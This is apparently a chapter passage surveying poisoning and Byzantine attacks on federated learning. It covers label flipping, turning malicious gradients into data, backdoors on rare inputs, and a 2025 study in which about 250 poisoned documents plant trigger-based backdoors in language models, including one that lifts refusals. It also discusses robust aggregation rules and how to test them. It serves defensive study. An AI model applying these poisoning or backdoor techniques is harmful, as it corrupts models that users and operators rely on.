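Sharing some training data reduces the disagreement between honest workers. If every honest worker adds the same examples to its own data until they make up a share p of the total, the differences between honest gradients are multiplied by 1 − p, and G² by (1 − p)². A share of 20% cuts G² by 36%, which also lowers the heterogeneity part of the error floor. The model then learns partly from the shared examples, which helps only if they resemble the cases that matter. Shuffling all the data among the workers would reduce the differences further. A data-centre operator can do this, but it is rarely an option for hospitals.

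## When the data are corrupted and the worker is not

The rules so far assume that a bad worker may send any vector, but many real failures are milder. A hospital's records may contain wrong diagnoses, or users of a company's mail system may mark spam as legitimate, while the software computes every gradient correctly. Such a worker is poisoned rather than Byzantine, because someone can change its examples or labels but not how it computes gradients from them.

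Guarantees against Byzantine workers also cover workers with poisoned data, but they may be stronger than poisoning requires. Poisoning is the easier attack to carry out, because the attacker needs only a way to contribute data, not control of a machine. It is also harder to prove because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a poisoner can hand over its whole dataset, show that it did the computation correctly, and insist that the data are genuine.

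### What a wrong label does to a gradient

Logistic regression shows the effect of a wrong label exactly. The model gives an example with features x a probability p of having label 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

If the label in the data is y, which is 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual loss is

(p − y) · x

Suppose x = (2, 1), the correct label is 1, and the current model gives p = 0.73. The correct gradient is −0.27 · (2, 1) = (−0.54, −0.27). If someone flips the label to 0, the gradient becomes 0.73 · (2, 1) = (1.46, 0.73), which points the opposite way and is 2.7 times as long.

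Since p − y always lies between −1 and 1, neither gradient can be longer than x, which has length 2.24. The attacker who controlled an average of five numbers by sending −504 could not have produced that value by flipping labels.

A flipped label produces a larger gradient as the model improves. When the model gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.99, the gradient from the flipped label is 99 times as long as the gradient from the correct one. But if only 10% of the copies of this example are mislabeled, the average gradient is zero at p = 0.9, and the model still gives the right answer. To change the answer, the attacker has to mislabel more than half of the similar examples. That takes many mislabeled examples if every worker has similar ones, but very few if one worker has nearly all of them.

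### Label flipping in a benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table shows accuracy averaged over the defences, two training algorithms, and both similar and uneven data:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Label flipping | 91.5% | 70.1% |
| Reversed gradients | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6% | 70.1% |
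| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |

Label flipping did far less damage than most of the attacks that send arbitrary vectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this version of label flipping was designed to produce one chosen wrong answer rather than to ruin accuracy. Attacks that send arbitrary vectors can also fail, as *A Little Is Enough* did almost completely on CIFAR-10, where its formula gave too small a shift.

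### When the plain average beats robust rules

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the plain average can withstand poisoned labels better than robust aggregators if honest workers' data differ enough.

In the earlier hospital example, six honest hospitals send 0 and three send 3, so the honest mean is 1. A tenth, Byzantine hospital sent −10, which brought the average of all ten to −0.1. If the tenth hospital can only flip labels, and this limits it to −1, the average is 0.8, an error of 0.2. The median is 0, an error of 1, and a trimmed mean with f = 1 gives 0.75, an error of 0.25. Both robust rules have larger errors than the average because ignoring unusual honest hospitals shifts the result more than including the bad one does.

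If all nine honest hospitals had sent 1, the average would again be 0.8, but the median and the trimmed mean would both be exactly 1. The average therefore does better than the other two only when honest workers disagree.

The general argument compares two distances. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean, and let ξ be the distance from the honest mean to the most unusual honest worker's gradient. The f poisoned workers can move the average by at most (f/n) · A. A robust rule has an error of up to ρξ, and Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can have a ρ below f/(n − 2f) or 1, whichever is smaller. If A equals ξ, the squared errors compare as follows, in units of ξ²:

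| Share of workers poisoned | Largest error of the plain average | Smallest bound for a robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 1 |

Averaging has an error guarantee even when most workers are poisoned, because the guarantee requires only that A be finite. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can reduce the error below the order of (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ², unless it knows which workers are poisoned. Averaging reaches this order whenever A is not much larger than ξ.

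They justify that condition for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two labels. If the features are never negative, as with pixel values, A and ξ have the same kind of upper bound, which depends on the number of classes and the size of the workers' average features. When each honest worker has data from one class that no other worker has, ξ is close to its bound, so A cannot be much larger than ξ.

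In the experiments, one of ten workers had poisoned labels, with each label b changed to 9 − b or to the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. For softmax regression on MNIST, averaging was clearly the worst rule when all workers had similar data, but the best when each worker held images of a single digit. In that second case it beat the trimmed mean, centred clipping and LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels. The order was the same for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed outright. Measured values of A and ξ were close in this setting, as they should be under the theory.

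Every rule still performed much worse than training without an attack. This gap is partly unavoidable, because the poisoned worker held all the images of one class, and neither averaging nor filtering can supply the correct labels.

The result is a poor reason to return to averaging in general, because one worker that sends an arbitrary vector removes the whole advantage. To use averaging, the server would need assurance that workers compute their gradients correctly and that A is limited. In softmax regression, A is limited if the corruption only flips labels, but it may not be if the corruption changes the examples.

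### Training loss and new data

Without a limit on A, preparing for Byzantine workers turns out to cost little extra. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether it is overkill when the real threat is bad data. They studied losses whose squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss. If f workers can have any data at all, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess honest loss below the order of

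(f/n) · G²/μ

where G² is the heterogeneity and μ is the constant of proportionality. A trimmed mean with worker momentum reaches the same order even if those f workers are Byzantine. A designer who knew that every attacker was merely a poisoner could therefore improve the guarantee only by a constant factor.

The same paper distinguishes corruption concentrated in a few workers from corruption dispersed across all of them. The error is of order 0.1 · G²/μ if a tenth of the workers have entirely bad data, and of order 0.1 · σ²/μ if a tenth of every worker's data is bad, where σ² is the gradient variance within one worker's data. Concentrated corruption is worse when workers differ from one another more than the examples within a worker do. Dispersed corruption needs a robust rule inside each worker, because every worker has some bad data and the server can't solve the problem by filtering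 out whole workers.

These results are about the loss that training minimises. On new data there is a gap between the two attackers, which *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* derives from stability. Suppose that one honest worker replaces one training example. If this changes the trained model's expected loss on any data point by at most ε, then the average gap between training loss and loss on new data is also at most ε. For convex losses, and a server that averages the n − f updates whose largest variance is smallest, bad workers raise ε by an amount of order

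f/(n − f) if they are poisoned

√(f/(n − 2f)) or more if they are Byzantine and f is at least n/3

With 15 workers, these quantities are 0.5 and 1 at f = 5, and 0.88 and 2.6 at f = 7.

An example with three workers shows where the difference comes from. In one dimension with f = 1, the rule averages the two updates closest to each other. Assume that no data point can produce a gradient outside the range from −1 to 1. Two honest workers send 1 and −1, and a Byzantine worker sends 2, so the output is 1.5. The Byzantine worker watches the honest updates and switches to sending one million once a single honest example changes. The server then averages the honest pair and gets about 0, so changing one example shifts the output by about 1.5 in every round.

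A poisoned worker cannot react like this because its data are fixed before training. It also cannot send 2. It can still exploit the way the rule chooses a pair. If the honest workers send 0 and −1 and the poisoned worker sends 0.99, the output is 0.495. Changing one honest example may turn the 0 into −0.02, which is closer to −1 than to 0.99, so the output becomes −0.51. The output changes by about 1, and the range of possible gradients limits how large this change can be.

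Nobody has proved that the gap grows in this way when f is below n/3, the range in which most designers hope to operate. In a simulation with 15 workers, Byzantine workers did more harm than workers with poisoned data for every f from 1 to 7, but the data were designed to be a worst case. The gap at small f may be only a constant factor.

### Turning a malicious gradient into data

A poisoner who can choose examples as well as labels may be able to reproduce a malicious gradient. Linear regression is the simplest case. The loss for one data point is ½(θ·x − y)², and its gradient is (θ·x − y) · x. To produce any vector g, the attacker submits

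x = g and y = θ·g − 1

The term in brackets then equals 1, so the gradient is g, and a single data point has had the same effect as a Byzantine worker.

Farhadkhani and colleagues used this construction in 2022 as part of a more general equivalence for personalised federated learning, in which every participant has its own model and a penalty pulls each one towards a shared model. They proved that if an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending gradients, it can get arbitrarily close to the same target with a dataset. The argument works backwards from the attack:

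1. The malicious gradients settle down to a fixed vector.
2. The attacker finds a personal model that would exert the same pull on the shared model.
3. It labels many examples as that personal model would, so that honest training on them reproduces the model.

The proof assumes convex losses, a constant step size, and a gradient attack that converges. It also assumes that the learning method recovers a participant's preferred model from enough data, a property Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for linear and logistic regression. The attacker may need a lot of data, or data that are very conspicuous. In linear regression, the features of the attacker's single point grow in proportion to the number of users and its label grows with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it.

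On MNIST, an attacker needed much less data to train a model that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. It created 2,000 images close to the boundaries between classes, where labels are most informative, and these outweighed 60,000 correctly labelled ones. The attack worked when the penalty was the squared distance between personal and shared models, which puts no limit on how much a distant personal model can influence the shared one. The gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was the unsquared distance, for the same reason that the geometric median resists distant updates.

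The equivalence does not carry over directly to neural networks, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies that case experimentally. At each training step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient and searches for images that would produce it, adjusting the pixels a little at a time and keeping them within the valid range. The search may fail because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the number of parameters in a network.

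The poisoning often succeeded anyway. With plain stochastic gradient descent and averaging, images imitating the *A Little Is Enough* attack caused three of four runs to diverge at just 1% of each batch. With MultiKrum set up for 10% bad inputs, 5% poison drastically reduced accuracy because MultiKrum kept about 91% of the poisoned images' gradients. Images imitating a simple reversal of the gradient almost never got past MultiKrum at 5%.

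The attack failed against Adam, a widely used training method that rescales its steps. With 20% of the data poisoned, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the model took 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy. Sending the malicious gradients directly reduced accuracy to about 10% under either training method, using only 1% of the inputs. Poisoning can therefore be as destructive as a gradient attack, but is less reliable.

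Bouaziz and colleagues also gave their poisoner unusual powers. It knows the current model and the aggregation rule, has data similar to the training set, and makes new poison at every step. Someone who posts misleading text on the internet knows little about the model or the rule and can't update the poison at each step. A federated worker knows enough and can make new poison each step, but it could usually send the malicious gradient directly. The attack matters most where something forces workers to compute gradients honestly but doesn't fix their data in advance.

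### Backdoors on rare inputs

The attacks described so far try to make the whole model worse, whereas a backdoor leaves it almost unchanged except on inputs the attacker chooses. The backdoor in *A Little Is Enough* is triggered by a bright square, which the attacker has to add to each image. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) instead used rare natural inputs, so nobody has to alter the inputs once the model is in use. For example, models learned to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

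Average accuracy cannot reveal such a backdoor. If the backdoor targets one input in 10,000, getting every targeted input wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none. The backdoor also barely changes the honest loss, so training can provably reach a small honest gradient and still leave a working backdoor in the model.

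Few honest workers have examples of the rare input, so few honest gradients counteract the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues needed only 0.5% to 1% of users to be malicious. In the pure data-poisoning version, those users mix mislabelled rare examples with ordinary ones and train normally. In a stronger version, they also move their model back towards the shared one during training so that the update stays below the server's length limit.

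This explains why clipping had seemed more effective in earlier work. In an older attack, the attacker multiplied an update by a large factor to replace the shared model in one round, and Sun and colleagues found that clipping and a little added noise largely stopped it. Clipping, noise, Krum and MultiKrum all failed to stop the rare-input attacks. Filtering also removed honest users with diverse data. Wang and colleagues proved that finding a backdoor in a given model is NP-hard, so no efficient general test exists unless P = NP, though efficient tests may still work on particular backdoors.

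Filtering looks better in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table covers label flipping and six backdoor attacks on MNIST, some of which also manipulate the update. The success rate is the share of targeted inputs for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Rule | Success, similar data | Success, uneven data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 84% | 69% | 89.6% |
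| Norm clipping | 85% | 67% | 91.5% |
| Centred clipping | 84% | 64% | 88.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 79% | 60% | 89.0% |
| Geometric median | 71% | 55% | 94.8% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 49% | 58% | 86.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 40% | 45% | 90.1% |
| MultiKrum | 15% | 50% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 16% | 42% | 88.4% |
| Bulyan | 15% | 40% | 87.5% |
| FLAME | 9% | 35% | 95.3% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips those in the largest group to their median length and adds noise. Clipping alone was no better than averaging. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan resisted the attack well when the honest workers had similar data, but with uneven data the attacker succeeded on 40% to 50% of its targets. Accuracy would not have revealed the attack, since Krum and the plain average differ by about one point in accuracy and by 68 points in attack success rate on similar data.

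The figures in the table are averages over fixed attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned their attacks to the defence. A low figure is therefore evidence only that the defence works against an attacker who does not know its rule.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. Until recently, researchers usually stated an attack's strength as that percentage. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish into each training set. They counted the attack as successful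 if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The result was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that teaches a pretrained model how to behave. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

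Logistic regression suggests why dilution fails. If one feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the gradient for its weight is (p − y) times the feature, which is zero for every clean example. Only poisoned examples change that weight, so more clean data cannot pull it back. The analogy to language models is rough because they share parameters between tasks. Continued training on clean text did gradually weaken a backdoor that switched a language model's output from English to German.

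The experiments do not show whether such backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. They also cover only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes an agent act maliciously in a particular situation may need more examples.

The finding is a problem for defences designed to tolerate f bad workers out of n. Suppose an operator distributes the training text at random among 100 workers. The 250 poisoned documents reach about 92 of them, so almost every worker is slightly poisoned and, strictly speaking, there is no honest majority. If all 250 documents go to one worker, f is only 1, but most of that worker's text is still clean and its updates may look ordinary.

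Counting individual documents instead of workers does not help. When 0.00016% of documents are poisoned, the lower bound f/(n − 2f) on κ is below two millionths, so an ideal rule would keep its output extremely close to the honest average. That would protect the average loss very well, but it would not limit how the model responds to a phrase that appears in no honest document. Bareilles and colleagues cite the finding as a reason why robust aggregation matters beyond distributed training. It is at least as good a reason to report how many poisoned examples a defence withstands, and to test for the behaviour the poisoning is meant to cause.

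## Setting the parameters, testing the defence and counting its cost

Most robust rules have settings that somebody must choose before training, and a bad choice can reduce accuracy more than an attack would. The work falls into five steps:

1. Estimate f, the largest number of Byzantine workers in any one round.
2. If the rule clips updates, set the threshold from the lengths of real ones.
3. Train without an attack and compare the accuracy with that of plain averaging.
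4. Attack the system using full knowledge of its rule and settings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with more uneven data, other numbers of workers and other shares of attackers.

### Estimating f

Among ten hospitals, choosing f means judging how many could have a software fault, a corrupted database or a dishonest employee at the same time. Among phones, f depends mostly on how many an attacker has the resources to control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimated that attackers who only feed bad data to an app could control up to 0.1% of the phones in a large system. Attackers who rewrite the updates must break into each phone, which limits them to about 0.01%.

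f should be higher than the average number of Byzantine workers per round, because the server samples new workers every round and some samples contain more than the average. Suppose 10% of a large pool is Byzantine and each round uses 50 workers. The average round has five Byzantine workers, but 38% of rounds have more. Setting f = 12, or 24% of the round's workers, means only about one round in a thousand exceeds the limit, but it raises the smallest possible κ from 0.13 to 0.46. Larger rounds need a proportionally smaller margin. With 500 workers, f = 72 (14%) gives about the same protection.

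Chen and colleagues proved that underestimating f is more dangerous than overestimating it, and they also measured the effects of both mistakes. Sixteen workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the server used a trimmed mean set to tolerate from zero to seven attackers. Either no workers attacked or four sent large random noise. Each cell gives the accuracy with very uneven data, then with nearly even data.

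| Rule built for | No attackers | Four attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0 (plain average) | 65.6%; 80.2% | 10.0%; 10.0% |
| f = 3 | 51.9%; 78.3% | 11.5%; 25.7% |
| f = 4 | 48.5%; 77.9% | 54.6%; 75.8% |
| f = 5 | 47.3%; 77.7% | 49.8%; 75.8% |
| f = 7 | 43.4%; 77.9% | 43.7%; 74.0% |

Setting f to 3, one too low, ruined the model even though the four attackers sent only noise. At that setting, noise gets past the trimming only if all four noise values fall on the same side of the honest values. This happens for about one parameter in eight, which was enough to keep accuracy below 26%.

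Setting f one too high made no measurable difference when the data were nearly even, but lost about five points when they were very uneven. The last row also shows the effect of not estimating f at all, because with 16 workers a trimmed mean with f = 7 averages the two middle values in each coordinate, which is the coordinate-wise median. Compared with the correct f, the median lost 2 points on nearly even data and 11 on very uneven data. A designer whose workers have similar data can therefore round f up generously. If their data are very different, the choice of f matters more, and the designer may gain more from reducing the differences than from refining the estimate.

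### Choosing a clipping threshold

FLAME sets its threshold to the median length of the current round's updates, so the threshold adjusts automatically as gradients shrink. In the earlier example with seven workers, the honest updates have lengths 1.35, 1.41, 1.42, 1.44 and 1.49, and both attackers' updates have length 14.1. The threshold is therefore 1.44, the length of an honest update. FLAME also shortens up to half of the honest updates, so the designer should check in a run without attackers that training doesn't slow down too much.

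Attackers can learn the threshold, or guess it from their own honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave attackers the threshold in their tests, and every malicious update had exactly the maximum length allowed.

They also recommend a limit on how much data one worker may use, because more mislabelled examples make a poisoned update longer and more harmful. But when at most 1% of workers were corrupt, even corrupt workers with a thousand times the average worker's data had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset. The server cannot check how many examples a phone has used, so the app must enforce the limit. The limit therefore works only against attackers who type bad data into the app without rewriting it.

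### Accuracy without an attack

An operator who has never measured the system's normal accuracy cannot notice a small attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but stays between 78% and 82% because of an attack. Its owner has nothing to compare it with and assumes that this is the best the task allows.

They measured the accuracy of many rules on CIFAR-10 without attackers, with 1,000 workers that held uneven data and 25 of them taking part in each round:

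| Rule | Accuracy | Loss against averaging, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average, norm clipping, trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% | 0.4 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 86.1% | 0.5 |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 |
| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 |
| Sign voting | 35.1% | 51.5 |

Krum performs much worse because it discards 24 of the 25 updates, while the trimmed mean's perfect score may be misleading. Shejwalkar and colleagues define the trimmed mean as dropping as many values at each end as there are compromised workers in the round. Without an attack that number is zero, so the trimmed mean is the plain average. A real server would have to set f in advance and would perform worse as a result, as the sixteen-worker experiment shows.

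A rough calculation shows when such a loss is worth accepting. Suppose an attack would reduce the plain average's accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the defence would stop it completely. The coordinate-wise median gives up 2.4 points in every run to avoid losing 76.6 in attacked runs, so it is worth using if more than about 3% of runs are attacked. The threshold is about 7% for Bulyan and 0.5% for MultiKrum. The real thresholds would be higher, because no defence stops every attack and an operator would notice a ruined model and retrain it.

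Robust defences also take longer to compute than averaging. Zhang and colleagues timed the defences in their benchmark on a small network for MNIST. Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and both medians took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, and divide-and-conquer took 735 times as long. The slowest, DeepSight, which examines each worker's model in detail and tests it on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. If averaging takes a millisecond, MultiKrum takes at most about a twentieth of a second, which hardly matters in a round that lasts minutes, but DeepSight takes almost half an hour.

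### Attacking with knowledge of the defence

Many attacks in published tests are fixed recipes, whereas a real attacker could try things out first. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack, projected gradient ascent, does this in three steps:

1. Take some correct data and train the current model in the wrong direction, so that its loss rises. The change in parameters is the malicious update.
2. Rescale it to the average length of the honest updates the attacker can compute, or to the clipping threshold.
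3. Run the server's own rule on copies of the update multiplied by different factors. Keep the factor that moves the output farthest from the honest average. Against MultiKrum, keep the largest factor at which the rule still selects every malicious update.

Step 3 works against any rule, since the attacker only has to run it.

Fixed attack recipes can miss a rule's weaknesses, as the plain average's score in the 2025 benchmark shows. Averaging kept a mean accuracy of 62.4% on MNIST under attacks that manipulate updates, but a single worker can reduce it to about 10% by sending a large enough vector. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects attackers who did not try to exploit averaging, and the attacks on the other rules may also have been mild.

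A test can also give attackers more information than they could use in practice. Some attacks need to see the honest workers' updates from the current round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that such an attacker has to wait for the slowest honest worker before computing its own update, and may then miss the round's deadline. It makes sense to run each attack twice, once with all the honest updates and once with only the corrupted workers' own data. The first run shows how much damage the attack could do with full information, and the second is closer to what a corrupted phone could do.

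### The 2021 argument for simple defences

By 2021, researchers were testing attacks that needed up to 25% of the workers and defences meant to survive 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that nobody could corrupt so many. Google's Gboard keyboard had roughly a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At their estimate of about $25 per device, those phones would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might corrupt 10% or more of the phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

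They tested plain averaging with the shares they considered realistic. They used 34,000 workers for FEMNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with 25 or 50 workers taking part in each round.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of workers poison their data | 0.01% manipulate their updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
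| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The FEMNIST figures come from the paper's introduction and do not match its results section, which gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates.

More importantly, the last column makes averaging look better than it is because Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Their attackers multiplied the malicious update by a factor as large as 10²⁰, and the model stopped learning as soon as the server picked one of them. The 82.9% on CIFAR-10 is therefore roughly the accuracy of the best model before the server first picked an attacker. With 25 workers per round and a share of 0.01%, the server picks an attacker in about one round in 400, which leaves time to train a decent model. (A share of 0.01%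 is a tenth of one worker out of 1,000, so it presumably stands for a chance of selection.) In a round of 5,000 phones at the same share, the chance of picking at least one attacker is 39%. An unprotected average would get through ten such rounds less than 1% of the time.

Norm clipping removes this problem, and the evidence for it is much stronger. With up to 1% of workers corrupt, every attack reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, whether the server used clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. On FEMNIST with 10% corrupt, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping did. Clipping also needs the least computation of the three. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean had an advantage only in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers manipulating their updates. They were unaffected, while clipping lost up to 5 points, as one would expect from a rule that lets small harmful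 changes through round after round.

When the participants were organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only poisoned data. They used 50 organisations, each collecting data from many users, and either spread the corrupt users evenly across all 50 or grouped them in a few. The poisoning had a negligible effect even with plain averaging. They ruled out manipulated updates without an experiment, arguing that banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk criminal liability.

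### Where simple defences fall short

That last argument covers attackers but not faults. A hospital can send wrong updates for months because of a software bug, without deliberately breaking any contract. If ten hospitals train together, one faulty hospital makes up 10% of the workers and takes part in every round. That share is a thousand times the 0.01% considered realistic for phones.

In their estimates for phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already stops fake accounts. They say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its registration checks before it deploys federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means that much of the measured safety comes from those checks rather than from the aggregation rule. Their paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Even their lower estimate, 0.01%,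 amounts to 100,000 phones for Gboard. These would cost about $2.5 million to buy, which is well within the budget of a large criminal group or a government.

They also studied only attacks on overall accuracy, and clipping does little against backdoors on rare inputs. The 2021 paper acknowledges in its appendix that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time. An operator might accept this risk for a keyboard that suggests the next word, but should not accept it for a model that reads X-rays.

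Attacks have also improved. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested defences with 30 workers, up to half of them Byzantine, on the assumption that the server knows neither f nor the type of attack. No defence was best throughout:

- Centred clipping failed completely on all three datasets against an attack that exploits its use of momentum.
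- Divide-and-conquer largely withstood three attacks on overall accuracy on one dataset of clothing images, but not two backdoor attacks.
- FreqFed, a defence that groups updates after filtering out their high-frequency components, withstood a backdoor attack and inner-product manipulation separately. It failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other.

Their remedy is to run several rules and combine the results. The combinations avoided the worst failures, but took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3 seconds for Krum. Yue and colleagues then designed a new attack, Trapsetter, which steers the model towards a nearby point where it performs badly. It did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks, even against the combined defences. Because the tests used 30 workers and so many attackers, the results are a warning for groups of organisations but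 little evidence about training across a billion phones.

For phones, the newest evidence mostly supports the 2021 study. Chen, Zhao and colleagues repeated well-known attacks on image, text and tabular data, selecting workers at random and letting their data, computing power and connections differ. They found that idealised tests often exaggerate the danger. Several attacks that had looked reliably strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal performance, and success varied much more between datasets. They object to the usual set-ups partly because of the number of workers an attacker would have to corrupt. If a server picks 10 of 100 workers and an attack needs four corrupt ones in a round, the attacker must corrupt 71 workers to be 99% certain of getting those four.

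They also listed what 14 federated-learning platforms offer. All 14 provide plain averaging, and 11 provide no robust rule. The other three provide Krum, and two of those also provide Bulyan. Krum and Bulyan were the two filters that lost the most accuracy without an attack in the 2021 tests. Norm clipping is a better default for large populations of phones, but it is not enough for small groups of organisations or for models where a backdoor would be dangerous.

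### Varying the data and the workers

Step 5 matters because the ranking of defences changes with the data. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covered 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and type of data. It used a much larger share of attackers than the 2021 study considered realistic. The table gives rounded accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks that manipulate updates and over two training algorithms. Unlike the other rules, FLTrust has clean data on the server.

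| Rule | Similar data | Uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide-and-conquer | 76% | 64% |
| FLAME | 75% | 60% |
| FLTrust | 74% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72% | 66% |
| MultiKrum | 70% | 59% |
| Krum | 70% | 51% |
| Bulyan | 69% | 57% |
| Geometric median | 67% | 67% |
| Norm clipping | 65% | 66% |
| Centred clipping | 65% | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | 63% | 60% |
| Plain average | 60% | 54% |

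Clipping is among the weaker defences when the data is similar. With uneven data, it matches the medians and beats every filter that discards whole updates, mainly because the filters get worse. A designer who tested only with similar data would choose divide-and-conquer or FLAME and lose 12 to 15 points when the data is uneven. On MNIST, clipping averaged 77.9%, third among the 17 defences, behind FLTrust and divide-and-conquer. These results give some support to simple defences well outside the conditions of the 2021 study, but only against attacks that were not tuned to defeat them.

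The share of attackers also changes how the defences rank. When it rose from 10% to 48% on MNIST, Krum lost about 35 points and FLAME about 20, while divide-and-conquer and FLTrust each lost about one. Against data poisoning and backdoors, FLAME held up best, while divide-and-conquer and FLTrust deteriorated most.

In the 2021 study, the number of workers per round had no noticeable effect on the robust rules as long as the share of attackers stayed the same. It did affect plain averaging, because a larger round is more likely to contain an attacker.

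### Common testing mistakes

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 prominent papers on defences. They found that about 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which they consider naturally resistant to attack, and 40% used simplistic attacks such as flipped labels. They also re-examined three defences and found that such choices led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

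Every test of a defence needs a run with plain averaging under the same attack, to show how much damage the attack does on that dataset without the defence. If plain averaging loses two points of accuracy and the defence loses one, the experiment has shown almost nothing, whatever the defence's final accuracy. This comparison is safer than relying on a dataset's reputation for difficulty, because *A Little Is Enough* did far more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 benchmark.

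Weak attacks are harder to spot from the results, because they make the defence look good. One sign is that the attackers send the same kind of vector against every aggregation rule. Another is that the defence does well against noise and reversed gradients but has never been tested against an attack designed after it was published, as was the case for Krum in 2017.

Hidden tuning gives a defence information it would not have in use, most often f, the number of attackers. If the experimenter sets f to the exact number, the results describe a server that already has this information, and the sixteen-worker experiment shows how far accuracy can fall when f is wrong by one. Thresholds and learning rates raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues needed lower learning rates for some defences on uneven data, and one defence, FoolsGold, could not run on CIFAR-10 with its fixed settings. A simple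 check is to choose all settings on one dataset and use them unchanged on a second.

Khan and colleagues also warn against training algorithms that converge slowly. If a model has reached only half of its potential accuracy, its accuracy has less room to fall, so an attack on it looks mild. Comparing the no-attack result with published figures for the same model shows whether the model was undertrained.

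Reporting results from a single round can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. A run's highest accuracy hides a later collapse, as in the 2021 figures for averaging. An unstable attack may be at its strongest or weakest in the final round, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues want testers to report how an attack's success changes over time and how much it reduces normal accuracy. Plotting both for every round requires no extra training.

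## Checks that do not rely on comparing updates

All the rules so far look for bad updates by comparing updates with one another. This cannot work once half the workers are Byzantine, and it leaves some error even when nearly all are honest. More protection requires other information, such as trusted data or a second computation of the same update.

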